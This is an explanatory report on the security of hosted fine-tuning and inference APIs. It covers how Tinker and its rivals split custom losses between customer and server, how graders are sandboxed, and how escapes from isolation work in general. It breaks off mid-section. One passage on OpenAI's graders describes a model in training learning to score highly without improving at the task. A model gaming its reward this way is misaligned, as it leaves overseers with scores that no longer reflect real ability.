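# Security of Hosted Fine-Tuning and Inference APIs That Restrict Users to Fixed Operations

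## What do hosted training and inference services let a customer control?

Hosted AI services run language models on the provider's computers and give customers access over the internet. Some offer only inference, which means running a model to answer prompts. Others also offer fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the customer's own data. Few customers own the hardware to fine-tune the largest models. Fireworks AI's *Own Your AI* lists 64 Nvidia B200 processors for training all the parameters of a trillion-parameter model.

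The provider serves many customers, or tenants, on the same machines and must decide what each may do there. It can give a tenant a machine to run any code on, or it can offer only a short list of fixed operations, which are functions that the provider wrote and that tenants can call with data but cannot change. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, offers only fixed operations for both training and inference.

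### What fine-tuning changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that combines them with an input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Software usually works with the logarithm of that probability, called the logprob. A logprob of −1.84 means a probability of about 16 percent.

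During training, a program compares these probabilities with the tokens the model should have favoured and reduces the mismatch to one number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the loss. An optimizer uses the gradient to move the weights a small step towards a lower loss. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the result. Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions* describes two kinds of Tinker checkpoint: one holds only the weights and is used to generate text, while the other also holds the optimizer's internal state, so that training can resume where it stopped.

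Tinker does not normally touch the original weights at all. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights, the adapter, on top of it. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* gives the formula for one weight matrix W of the model:

W′ = W + BA

If W is an n by n matrix, B is n by r and A is r by n, where r is the rank. A 4096 by 4096 W holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, which is less than 0.8 percent of that number. Tinker's default rank in 2025 was 32, which doubles the adapter's size, and its maximum was 128, which makes the adapter one-sixteenth the size of W.

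Whether such a small addition is enough depends on the task. According to Thinking Machines, LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small sets of examples, but falls well behind on very large ones. Its rough rule for learning from examples is that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as there are tokens to learn. Fireworks AI says that full training can change behaviour in ways that adapters cannot. Neither company is neutral, since Thinking Machines sells Tinker, which began with LoRA alone, and Fireworks sells both methods.

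In the formula, W is the same for every customer, so a provider can load one copy of the base model and attach a different adapter for each customer. In its launch announcement, Thinking Machines said it chose LoRA because several training runs can share one pool of computing power, which lowers the cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had early access to Tinker, likewise noted in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* that the server can batch different users' requests together. This sharing matters for security because it puts different customers' work on the same hardware.

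### Five kinds of service

Hosted services differ in how much of the customer's own material ends up on the provider's machines. The cloud company Together AI sells the whole range, from bare clusters of GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) to an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, according to the product menu on its *Together Post-Training* page.

| Service | What the customer supplies | What runs on the server, and who wrote it |
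|---|---|---|
| Rented GPU | Nearly all the software | The customer's programs, above the provider's management layer |
| Uploaded container or model file | A packaged program, or a set of weights | The customer's program; for a bare model file, the provider's serving program |
| Ready-made training job | A dataset and some settings | The provider's complete training program |
| Low-level training operations | Tokens, scores and a sequence of calls | A few functions by the provider, in the order the customer calls them |
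| Text-only inference | A prompt and some settings | The provider's serving program |

Customers who rent a GPU or upload a container run code on the provider's hardware that the provider has never read, so the provider has to isolate that code. Some model file formats can also carry code, even though a model file should contain only numbers.

In a ready-made training job, the customer supplies no code. The cloud company Crusoe began selling one in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), the customer picks a base model from a list, uploads a dataset, adjusts some settings and submits the job. Crusoe's software does the training and returns the weights as a file, which the customer can download or run on Crusoe's servers. Fireworks also has a version in which the customer doesn't control the settings. The customer describes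 a task and uploads data, and an automated agent formats the data, chooses the base model and runs the trials.

Redwood Research described OpenAI's training services as the older approach, which worked well only for customers who wanted exactly the algorithm OpenAI had implemented. OpenAI has since been withdrawing from that business. Tinker instead splits the training program into operations that the customer can combine. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists four: `sample` generates tokens, `forward_backward` computes gradients, `optim_step` updates the weights and `save_state` stores the state of the training run.

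Suppose a customer wants to improve a model's programming through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring function, the grader, rewards the good ones. The customer's script can run on an ordinary computer without a GPU. It sends a programming problem as tokens and calls `sample`, and the server returns an answer with its logprobs. The customer runs the answer against tests on its own machine and converts the result into a numerical score. The script then sends the tokens, logprobs and score through `forward_backward`. The server computes the gradients for the adapter and keeps them until `optim_step` applies them, and the cycle repeats. The provider receives the problem, the answer and the score, but not the tests. Tinker also has a method for customer-written loss functions, and that code stays with the customer too.

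Together AI divides the work in much the same way. The customer supplies the code for rewards and environments. When a model in training calls a tool, the customer's script runs the call in the customer's sandbox (a confined space for running untrusted programs) and returns the result.

A customer who calls low-level operations has far more control over the training algorithm than one who uploads a dataset, although neither runs their own code on the provider's machines. A provider that forbids customer code therefore gives up less flexibility than one might expect.

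Text-only inference gives the customer the least control. Cloudflare's *Inkling* gives an example of a request that Cloudflare passes on to Tinker. The request names a model, sets a limit of 512 tokens and contains the beginning of a sentence about the capital of France. The reply contains a short passage of the model's reasoning, the word "Paris" and some token counts, but no logprobs or gradients. Customers might not expect the prompt to go through Cloudflare before it reaches Thinking Machines.

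Whether customers share hardware is a separate choice that the provider can make for most of these services. In *Own your intelligence*, Fireworks AI offers the same training interface in two forms. The serverless form trains adapters on shared infrastructure and charges by the token. The dedicated form reserves capacity for one customer, charges by the GPU-hour and allows training of all weights. Crusoe likewise rents out GPUs by the hour for inference but continues to run them itself. A dedicated deployment of this kind can keep other customers off the hardware, but the provider still operates it.

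### Tinker's place in the market

Thinking Machines launched Tinker, its first commercial product, on 1 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025). Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had started the company that February. Tinker began as a free private beta with a waiting list, and its first users included Redwood Research and research groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley. Thinking Machines opened the service to everyone on 12 December 2025 (*Tinker* announcement). The same release added image input and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

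Tinker opened with 14 text-only models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. By 15 October 2026, Thinking Machines had added more than 20 others, and the models on offer ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. One addition was the company's own model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that the company had released Inkling with weights that anyone can download and had made it available for fine-tuning on Tinker at the same time.

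Thinking Machines changes which models customers can use on Tinker. By November 2026 its *Models & Pricing* included a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at $32 per million training tokens, compared with $0.74 for the smallest Qwen model. The company had retired the Llama models and much of the older Qwen range in June. Customers cannot train or run a retired model on Tinker, and an adapter is of little use without the exact base model it modifies. Customers who had downloaded their adapters could still combine them with the public base weights elsewhere. Their control in this case depends less on the interface than on Tinker allowing the download and the base model being public.

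Rivals have adopted the design. Together AI advertises its training interface as "Tinker-compatible", and Fireworks has made its own Training API generally available. Together AI's advertising suggests that Tinker's short list of operations has become something of a convention, though it does not show how many customers use it. Tinker is also adding plain inference, which was still in beta in November 2026 and covered only the company's own models.

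An AI system, rather than a person, may run the customer's side of the loop. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Thinking Machines' own showcase, in which the company's newest model, Inkling 2 Small, wrote evaluations, prepared data, compared training recipes and fine-tuned a small Qwen model. The work took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost 426 dollars.

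### Who has something to lose

Four parties matter for the security of such a service: the customer, the other tenants, the provider and an intruder from outside.

The customer supplies much of what is worth stealing. Its training data may include confidential records, and when the base model is public, that data is often what sets the customer's model apart. Its reward code defines what it counts as good work. The adapter holds what the model learned from both in a file that is much smaller than the base model, so it is easier to steal, and anyone with the same base model can use it. Customers may also want to protect their work from their own colleagues. Tinker offers a role that can run inference on a finished model but cannot view the training runs or the checkpoints for resuming them. By default, though, every member of the organisation can read and write work that nobody has assigned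 to a particular project.

Other tenants have the same things to protect, but each is also a possible attacker, and the provider usually knows them only as paying accounts. Thinking Machines says that organisations on Tinker are completely isolated from each other. This describes who can open which records and checkpoints, but leaves open what might leak through shared hardware.

The provider wants to protect its machines, its software and, if they are secret, its base weights. Redwood Research pointed out that a Tinker user can train a model, sample from it and download the adapter (B and A in the formula) without ever holding the base weights (W). This protects little for most of Tinker's catalogue, because W is public anyway. Inkling 2 Small was briefly an exception. Thinking Machines released it for training on 6 November 2026, but the weights were not due until the following week, 智东西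 reported, so for some days outsiders could adapt the model but not copy it. The protection would matter all the time for a company whose models are permanently closed.

The interests of customer and provider also conflict. Thinking Machines states that all customer content on Tinker belongs to the customer and that the company never trains on that content. This is a promise about the company's conduct, and customers must still send their data to its servers to train their models.

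The provider and the customer both want correct results, but errors can occur without an attacker, and the customer can't easily check for them because the computation is out of view. Reinforcement learning uses one program to generate answers and another to train the model on them, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In an example from Together AI, a token has a log probability of −1.842 in the generator and −1.845 in the trainer, which is a harmless difference. Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Fireworks AI warns that a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks are used and so affect everything that follows. The company publishes the KL divergence between the two programs (zero when their probability distributions agree) for each model it offers, and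 regards values below 0.01 as good enough for production.

A Tinker customer can make a similar comparison, because both programs return logprobs to its script. Agreement would show that the two programs run the same model, but not that it is the model the customer is paying for.

How much of these assets an intruder can take depends on where he breaks in. With a stolen customer key, he can call the operations the key permits on the projects it opens. If he breaks into the provider's servers, he may find the data and adapters of many customers, but he will not find reward code that ran only on a customer's own machine.

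## How can customers write their own training algorithm without sending code to the server?

A Tinker customer's own script chooses the examples and scores the answers. The loss is harder to handle entirely on the customer's machine, because training needs its gradient with respect to the model's weights, which are on the provider's server. Tinker splits this calculation at the logprobs. The customer's machine calculates how the loss depends on each logprob, and the server calculates how each logprob depends on the weights. The server receives only one number per token from the customer's loss function.

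### One training step

| Operation | The customer sends | The server returns |
|---|---|---|
| `sample` | Prompt tokens, the number of answers wanted, sampling settings | Answer tokens, the reason each answer ended, logprobs on request |
| `forward_backward` | Token sequences, numbers for the loss, the name of the loss | Logprobs of the target tokens, the total loss |
| `optim_step` | A learning rate and similar settings | A short response |
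| `save_state` | A name and, optionally, a lifetime | The path of the stored checkpoint |

Besides the logprobs of the answer, a customer who calls `sample` can request those of every token in the prompt, according to Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.SampleResponse*. (Such numbers also reveal something about the weights, which matters if the weights are secret.)

The customer's script then packs each training example into what Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* calls a Datum, which holds a sequence of tokens and the numbers that the loss needs at each position. The model predicts the next token at each position, so the script shifts the targets by one. In Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202*, the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." becomes six positions. The four that predict the rest of the prompt get a weight of 0, and the two that predict "Paris" and the full stop get a weight of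 1, so the model learns only from the answer. These token weights are multipliers in the loss, separate from the model's own weights.

`forward_backward` runs the model on the sequence to get the logprobs (the forward pass), then works back through the model to get the gradient (the backward pass). Thinking Machines' reference page for these calls, *TrainingClient*, lists gradients in the reply, but the company documents only logprobs and summary figures as outputs for individual losses. The server adds the gradient to those from earlier calls, so a customer can spread a large batch over several requests before `optim_step` changes the adapter. For `optim_step`, the customer sends only settings for an optimizer chosen at the start of the run.

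`save_state` doesn't transfer anything large either. The server writes the checkpoint to its own storage and returns its address. The checkpoint is kept for between one hour and ten years, or with no expiry date. A customer who wants the adapter in a standard format uses a separate export call, and can have the server encrypt the exported files so that only the customer's key can decrypt them.

### The losses that Tinker supplies

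In the ordinary version of `forward_backward`, the customer picks a loss by name. In the table, ℓ is the logprob of a target token under the model being trained, and w is the token's weight. In reinforcement learning, r is the trainer's probability for a token divided by the sampler's, which corrects for small differences between the two. The customer sets the advantage A for each token, using a positive value to make the token more likely and a negative value to make it less likely.

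| Loss | Inputs besides the token sequence | What the server computes |
|---|---|---|
| `cross_entropy` | Target tokens, token weights | −Σ wℓ |
| `importance_sampling` | Target tokens, sampling logprobs, advantages | −Σ rA |
| `ppo` | The same | −Σ of the smaller of rA and clip(r)A |
| `cispo` | The same | −Σ clip(r)Aℓ, treating clip(r) as a constant |
| `dro` | The same | An advantage-weighted objective with a quadratic penalty for drifting from the sampler |

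The clip function keeps r between two limits, by default 0.8 and 1.2, so that one lucky answer can't change the model too much. The tutorial computes four of these losses on the Paris sentence, assuming that the sampler gave each answer token a logprob of −1.5 and that the answer had an advantage of 1. Cross-entropy gives 1.1715. Importance sampling gives −5.1025, because the model gives both tokens much higher probabilities than the sampler's assumed ones. PPO caps each of the two ratios at 1.2 and gives −2.4, or −2.2 if the customer lowers the cap to 1.1. CISPO gives 1.4058, which is 1.2 times the cross-entropy.

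Tinker has two more losses for reinforcement learning. `gspo` clips one ratio for a whole sequence instead of one per token. `stable_reinforce`, still in alpha, addresses runs that fail because the sampler and the trainer have diverged, as Thinking Machines' *What's new* explains. For this loss, the server records extra information during sampling and looks it up during training, whereas in Tinker's usual design the Datum contains everything the loss needs.

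The server rejects any request that adds token weights to one of the first four reinforcement learning losses, but the customer can compute the advantages in any way. For example, a popular method called GRPO scores several answers to the same question and subtracts their average score from each. Tinker needs no special loss for this, since the customer's script can do the subtraction before it sends anything. The customer can also change how much long answers count by scaling their advantages.

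The customer can't adjust the formula itself, except through settings the provider offers. An older version of Thinking Machines' *Loss functions in Tinker* documentation described PPO's clipping limits as fixed, but customers can now set them.

### From any loss to a weighted sum

Tinker's built-in losses don't cover every training algorithm. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and its loss compares the two. The built-in losses treat each Datum separately, so none of them can make this comparison. For such algorithms, customers can write their own loss function in Python and pass it to `forward_backward_custom`.

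Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* states that Tinker does not "pickle" the function (Python's term for converting an object into bytes) or send it to the server. Instead, the two machines take turns:

1. The customer's machine sends the tokens, and the server returns the logprobs of the target tokens.
2. The customer's machine runs the loss function on the logprobs and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each one. PyTorch, the usual software library for this work, does so automatically.
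3. The customer's machine sends the tokens again, this time with one weight per target token, and the server runs its ordinary cross-entropy loss.

The chain rule of calculus explains why this gives the right gradient. Let θ stand for the trainable weights of the model and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ for the logprobs of the target tokens. The customer's loss is some function f of these logprobs:

L(θ) = f(ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓₙ(θ))

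Its gradient is

∂L/∂θ = Σ gᵢ · ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ, where gᵢ = ∂f/∂ℓᵢ

Each term has one factor for each machine. The customer's machine has f and the current logprobs, so it can compute gᵢ. The server has the model, so it can compute ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ. Now suppose the customer's machine computes the gᵢ once and the server treats them as plain numbers in a much simpler loss:

S(θ) = Σ gᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ)

S has the same gradient as L, Σ gᵢ · ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ. The server can already compute S because its cross-entropy loss is −Σ wᵢℓᵢ, which equals S when wᵢ = −gᵢ. North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Training.CustomLoss*, which documents a third-party version of the Tinker client, describes this change of sign.

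Suppose two target tokens have logprobs of −0.5 and −2.0, and the loss is the sum of their squares. This loss, which Thinking Machines uses as its simplest example, penalises a model for being unsure of the right token.

| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob ℓ | −0.5 | −2.0 | |
| Customer's loss, ℓ² | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| Derivative, 2ℓ | −1 | −4 | |
| Weight sent to the server | 1 | 4 | |
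| Server's loss, −wℓ | 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

The server computes a loss of 8.5, twice the customer's figure, but this does no harm because training uses only the gradient, which is the same for both losses at the current logprobs. If the second logprob rises from −2.00 to −1.99, the customer's loss falls by 0.0399 and the server's by 0.04. The gap is wider for a larger change, since a rise to −1.0 lowers the customer's loss by 3 and the server's by 4. The weights therefore give the correct gradient for only one update, and the customer needs new ones for the next.

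Weights can also be negative. One of Thinking Machines' examples trains a model on a multiple-choice question by comparing only the four answer letters. The customer lists the four letters as target tokens at the last position, and the server returns a logprob for each. Suppose B is correct, and the model's probabilities among the four letters are 25 percent for A, 50 percent for B, and 12.5 percent each for C and D. The derivative of the loss for each letter is its probability, minus 1 for the correct letter. The customer's machine sends the negatives of these derivatives as weights, which are −0.25, 0.5, −0.125 and −0.125. The server then makes B more likely and the other letters less likely, without needing a function for multiple-choice questions.

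This exchange requires little data. For 100,000 target tokens, at four bytes per number, the server sends 400 kilobytes of logprobs and the customer sends back 400 kilobytes of weights, not counting the tokens and message overhead.

### When the gradient is right

The model must not change between the two passes. If an update in between had moved the second logprob from −2.0 to −1.0, the correct weight would be 2, but the server would still use 4. To guard against this, Tinker runs a training client's requests in the order they were submitted, so a customer can queue `optim_step` early and it will still run after the second pass. If the customer's function fails or the customer cancels it, the client rejects the requests queued behind it and any submitted later. Otherwise, an optimizer step already in the queue could run without the gradient it was supposed to apply.

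The loss can also depend on the model only through the values that the server returns. It can include a test result or a score from another model, because the calculation treats these as constants. It cannot directly penalise large model weights, because the customer's function never receives them, though the optimizer's weight decay setting has a similar effect. To write a loss on the model's full distribution of predictions at a position, the customer must name every token in the vocabulary as a target.

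Baseten, another company that hosts models, has a similar interface, and its *Loss functions* describes a subtler problem with custom losses. Customers often adjust sampling to exclude unlikely tokens or make the output more or less random. Baseten's own recipes pass these settings to the built-in losses, which account for them. A custom loss receives only the logprobs, so Baseten advises customers who use one to sample without these adjustments.

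A loss function can be flawed even when its gradient is computed correctly. Fireworks' *Loss Functions* includes an example of GRPO with a penalty meant to keep the model close to an earlier reference version. For each token in the answer, the penalty is the model's logprob minus the reference model's logprob, multiplied by 0.001. The derivative of this penalty with respect to the model's logprob is 0.001 whatever the reference model predicts, so the reference affects the loss the customer sees but not the weights sent to the server. In effect, the code lowers every advantage by 0.001 and does not pull the model towards the reference. Thinking Machines regards the original GRPO penalty as mathematically inconsistent, and its own recipes put the penalty in the reward, where it does change the weights.

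The server can't detect when weights are accidentally misaligned with their tokens, because it accepts any weights and can't distinguish an error from a deliberate choice. Fireworks warns that such misalignment can "silently break objective semantics".

### What the second pass costs

Thinking Machines says a custom loss takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in one and up to 3 times as long. Fireworks gives the same figures for its own service.

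The first figure follows from the use of adapters. Because the base model is frozen, the backward pass can skip the gradients for the base model's weights and takes about as much compute as a forward pass. Counting a forward pass as one unit, a built-in loss needs two units and a custom loss needs three. In full training, the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so a custom loss would raise the total from three units to four, an increase of a third instead of a half.

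The delay has more to do with how Tinker shares its machines. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that a pool of machines works in lock-step, and each cycle serves adapters that often belong to different users. According to Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures*, an older page, a cycle took about 10 seconds, and a customer with no request waiting at the start of a cycle missed it. A customer can't send the second request of a custom loss until the first returns and the function has run. A custom loss may therefore run in one cycle, miss the next and finish in the third. That would account for the factor of 3, though Thinking Machines refers only to "implementation details" of its scheduling.

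An extra 20 seconds per batch matters little if the customer's tests take several minutes. A customer who runs thousands of short steps has good reason to prefer a built-in loss, and Thinking Machines invites customers to suggest useful ones to add. Baseten's built-in losses already include DPO, in beta, so its customers can train on preference pairs without the extra step.

### Losses on the inside of the model

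Between the input tokens and the final probabilities, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Some training methods work on these directly. For instance, a company building a search engine might train a model to give similar documents similar hidden states. Tinker's custom losses can't express this, because the loss function receives logprobs, not hidden states.

Fireworks has extended its interface to let customers write losses that use the model's hidden states. With the option `output="embedding"`, the customer's function receives a summary of the hidden states for each sequence, either their average over all positions or the state at the last one. If h is the summary and g is the derivative of the customer's loss with respect to each number in h, then by the chain rule the server can get the right gradient by differentiating the sum of g times h. Fireworks describes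 this exchange for logprobs but not for embeddings.

So the method isn't limited to logprobs. A provider could return any intermediate result and accept derivatives for it, as long as it is willing to write the function and reveal the values. Fireworks' documented call offers only the two kinds of summary and doesn't let users choose a layer or see every position, so a researcher who wants to penalise one internal feature of the model still needs their own machine or a rented one that runs their code.

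Fireworks has also extended `optim_step` so that it can divide the accumulated gradient by the number of tokens or sequences that contributed to it. Customers therefore do not need to know the size of the whole batch while they process its parts. Customers whose loss function already averages need to leave this setting off to avoid dividing twice.

### What the provider still learns

The provider receives the tokens, which the model needs to run, and the weight of each target token. It also knows the logprobs because it computes them. When the loss runs on the customer's machine, Tinker's client doesn't send the other fields in the Datum, though the customer's function can still use them. Baseten doesn't allow other fields in the Datum and tells customers to keep such values inside the function.

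The server can sometimes learn the values in a field that the customer never sends. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the customer wants the model to split its prediction between two tokens, 25 percent to one and 75 percent to the other, and stores these shares in a field that stays on the customer's machine. The loss multiplies each logprob by its share and changes the sign, so its derivatives are −0.25 and −0.75. The customer's machine therefore sends the server the weights 0.25 and 0.75, which are the same as the shares.

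Simple functions are easy to guess in the same way. In the example with the squares, the provider sees logprobs of −0.5 and −2.0 and weights of 1 and 4. Each weight is −2 times its logprob, and a few thousand more pairs would leave little doubt about the formula. With DPO, the signs of the weights are enough to reveal which answer the customer prefers. If the two answers in a pair start with equal total logprobs, the tutorial's simplified version sends 0.05 for each token in the preferred answer and −0.05 for each token in the rejected one.

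More complicated functions are better hidden, especially if their weights depend on scores that the provider never receives.

### Uploading the loss after all

Thinking Machines is also testing a faster method that reveals the customer's loss formula to the provider. Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* describes `create_custom_loss`, a call in alpha that uploads the loss to the server where the server supports it. Thinking Machines says the loss then runs in a single forward and backward pass.

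A tool called torch.fx runs the customer's Python function on stand-ins for the real numbers and records the mathematical operations it performs, so the customer's machine doesn't send the function as written. The function may use only PyTorch's and Python's mathematical operations, and it can't take a different path depending on a value, because a stand-in has no value to check. It also can't bring in tensors (arrays of numbers) from outside. Before training starts, Tinker rejects functions that break these rules.

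The uploaded version is less flexible than the one that stays on the customer's machine. It runs on one Datum at a time and adds up the results, so it can't compare the two answers in a DPO pair. It also requires the server to run a sequence of operations that the customer composed, even though the provider chooses which operations are allowed. Graders that run on the provider's servers raise the same problem on a larger scale.

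## How do providers limit customer code that has to run near the model?

Tinker's experimental uploaded loss runs a small piece of customer-composed arithmetic beside the provider's model. Some work needs more than arithmetic. In a ready-made reinforcement learning job, the provider's program runs the whole training loop and needs a score for every answer before it can update the model. A model that is learning to use tools has to pause mid-answer while some program runs the tool. Researchers who study a model's inner workings want to read its hidden states and change them while the model runs.

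Tinker and Together AI have customers run scoring and tools on their own machines, which works because tokens and scores are small. Hidden states are much larger. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per hidden state produces about 1.3 megabytes of hidden states per token. A 1,000-token prompt produces about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with 4 kilobytes of logprobs.

A provider can limit customer code by having customers write it in a small language, confining it in a sandbox, calling it in the customer's own cloud account, or accepting it only as a graph of permitted operations.

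### Graders without code

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer uploads prompts and defines a grader, and OpenAI does the sampling, scoring and training.

Most of these graders contain no code. The customer describes them in JSON, a text format for structured data, and OpenAI's *Graders* sets out what the description may contain:

- A string check compares two pieces of text and returns 1 or 0. It can test whether they are equal, whether they differ, or whether one contains the other.
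- A text similarity grader measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, using standard measures such as BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases.
- A model grader sends the answer to a second OpenAI model with the customer's instructions, and that model returns a number.

The customer uses double curly braces to mark where the service should insert text. That text can come only from the training example or the model's answer.

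A formula can combine several graders into one score. It may use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers, plus eight functions such as `min`, `floor` and `log`. In OpenAI's worked example, a model learns to answer questions about a fictional company's security. Each answer contains a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. A string check scores the verdict, a model grader scores the explanation, and the formula is

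0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation

An answer with the wrong verdict and an explanation scored at 0.75 still gets 0.375 overall. A customer who wants such answers to get 0 can multiply the two scores instead. The language has no "if", but customers can use `floor` to set a threshold. For example, `floor(explanation + 0.2)` is 1 when the explanation scores at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise.

The formula has no loops, so it always finishes after a few steps, and it can't open files or contact other machines. But the customer can't use any test that needs real computation, such as running a program the model wrote. Even simple checks can score an answer wrongly. OpenAI warns that an exact comparison gives no credit to a model that writes 1 where the reference has 1.0.

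The provider has to trust its own software to treat the customer's text as data. Templates are a likely place for this to fail. Data Designer, NVIDIA's tool for generating datasets, uses a template language called Jinja. Jinja also marks insertions with double curly braces, but it can do far more than insert text. NVIDIA's *Security* warns that when one user submits a template and another party's server fills it in, an attacker who escapes the template's restrictions can run code inside the server's program. OpenAI documents only the insertion of named values, which is easier to implement safely.

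Model graders are the most flexible because the customer can describe any standard in plain English. But the customer had to choose the grading model from a short list of OpenAI models and show OpenAI the standard. The grading prompt in OpenAI's example contains a fictional company's entire security policy.

The answer in this prompt comes from the model being trained, which can learn to write answers that the grader scores highly without getting better at the task. Limits on what the customer can run don't prevent this problem, which OpenAI calls "grader hacking". OpenAI suggests comparing the model's grades with those of human experts.

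### Python in a sandbox

OpenAI accepts Python code for checks that the small language can't express. The customer uploads a function called `grade`, which receives the model's answer and the training example and returns a number. If the function fails or returns anything else, the answer gets a score of 0.

Microsoft offers nearly the same service for OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists the same limits as OpenAI's, except for the number of processor cores.

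| Limit | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the code | 256 kB | 256 kB |
| Network access | None | None |
| Memory | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| Disk space | 1 GB | 1 GB |
| Running time | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Processor cores | 2 | 1 |
| Third-party packages | 16 | The same 16 |

Microsoft and OpenAI also differ outside the sandbox. Microsoft supports only two models as graders, fewer than OpenAI. It fails the whole training job if the customer's code raises too many errors, and it pauses a job when training and grading have cost $5,000.

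The limits on memory, disk, time and cores stop one customer from taking too much of a shared machine. The network ban does more for security, because it keeps the code from attacking other machines or sending data to them. Data could still leak through a grader's score, because OpenAI lets customers try a grader on a test answer and see the result. A grader that had read data it shouldn't have access to could encode that data in the digits of the score.

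The package list mainly determines which tasks are convenient, since customers can write the same functions into their own code if those functions fit into 256 kilobytes. The list includes RDKit, for chemistry, and scikit-bio, for biology.

A customer's Python grader can't use external resources, so it can't query a database, call a model, or download a compiler to test a Rust program. A formula can average its score with a model grader's score, but the Python function can't see the model grader's assessment. The function runs only after the answer is complete, so it can't serve as an environment where the model tries out tools.

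The provider must now rely on isolation to contain code that it has not read. If the grader runs programs that the model wrote, some of that code is outside the customer's control too.

### What an escape has to defeat

Every program depends on the operating system's kernel, which controls memory, files and hardware. A program gets access to these through system calls, and sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls.

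A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the other programs on the machine, but it shares the host's kernel with every other container there. An attacker can escape the container through a single serious flaw in that kernel or a mistake in the container's settings, and this has happened on real services.

gVisor, which Google developed, is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that sits between the customer's code and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker would normally have to take over gVisor, then find a flaw in the host that those requests can reach. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly under gVisor, and some programs don't work at all.

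Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, runs each workload in a small virtual machine with its own complete Linux kernel. The processor's virtualization features separate the virtual machine from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel must still break Firecracker, the host's support for virtual machines, or the processor itself to reach the host. Firecracker emulates only a few hardware devices, which leaves less to attack.

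Docker, whose software made containers popular, uses a separate kernel for each of its own sandboxes for AI agents. The sandboxes share no memory or programs with the host, but users can deliberately make exceptions to this isolation. For example, a forwarded connection can let a program in the sandbox sign with the user's SSH keys (which are used to log in to other machines) without receiving the keys. An attacker inside could use that connection without escaping the sandbox.

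The sandbox's location also matters. Union.ai, which sells software for running AI workflows, says in its *Security model* that if a sandbox runs in the same container as the program that started it, code that escapes can reach that program's secrets and cloud credentials. The company therefore recommends a separate, remote sandbox for untrusted code. By the same reasoning, a training provider would do better to run graders on a machine that holds no weights and no other customer's data.

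OpenAI and Microsoft list what a grader may use, but not what kind of sandbox it runs in or where that sandbox is. Customers can't tell from these limits whether another customer's grader would have to exploit one kernel flaw or several to reach their data.

### Code in the customer's own account

A provider can also keep the customer's code off its training servers and call it over a network. The training program sends the code an answer and waits for a score.

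For reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, the customer writes a reward function that runs on AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. The customer gives Bedrock permission to call the function, which belongs to the customer's account and has only the access that the customer grants it. Amazon still has to isolate the code from other customers' code, but it can use Lambda's existing isolation system, which is built on Firecracker.

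Microsoft has a more general version in preview. Its endpoint grader sends the model's answer to a web address, where the customer can run a grader in any programming language. Microsoft recommends it for scoring that needs access to the correct answers.

This arrangement resembles Tinker's, where the reward code also stays with the customer, but the calls go in the other direction. A Tinker customer's script controls the training and can pause it at any time. Here the provider controls the training, so the customer must keep a service running for the whole job and return scores promptly to avoid delaying it. The customer must also prevent anyone except the provider from calling the service. Otherwise, strangers could submit answers and learn from the scores what the customer rewards.

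The provider needs to trust very little because it receives only a number, though it must handle one that is late, missing or absurd. If customers may enter any web address, the provider must also check that the address doesn't lead to a machine inside its own network, since its server could send that machine requests that an outsider could not.

The customer regains access to almost everything the sandbox blocked, including databases, other models and large software packages. The code's privacy depends on where it runs. A Microsoft customer could host the endpoint on its own hardware and reveal only the scores. A Bedrock customer's function is separate from the training servers, but it still runs on Amazon's computers.

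### A graph of tensor operations

Calling the customer's machine works badly for hidden states because they are so large. NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), two linked projects led from Northeastern University, offered another solution. NNsight is a Python library for experiments on the inside of models. Its uses include reading hidden values at any layer, changing them and computing gradients, according to NDIF's *nnsight*. NDIF is the server software that runs these experiments on large models shared by many researchers.

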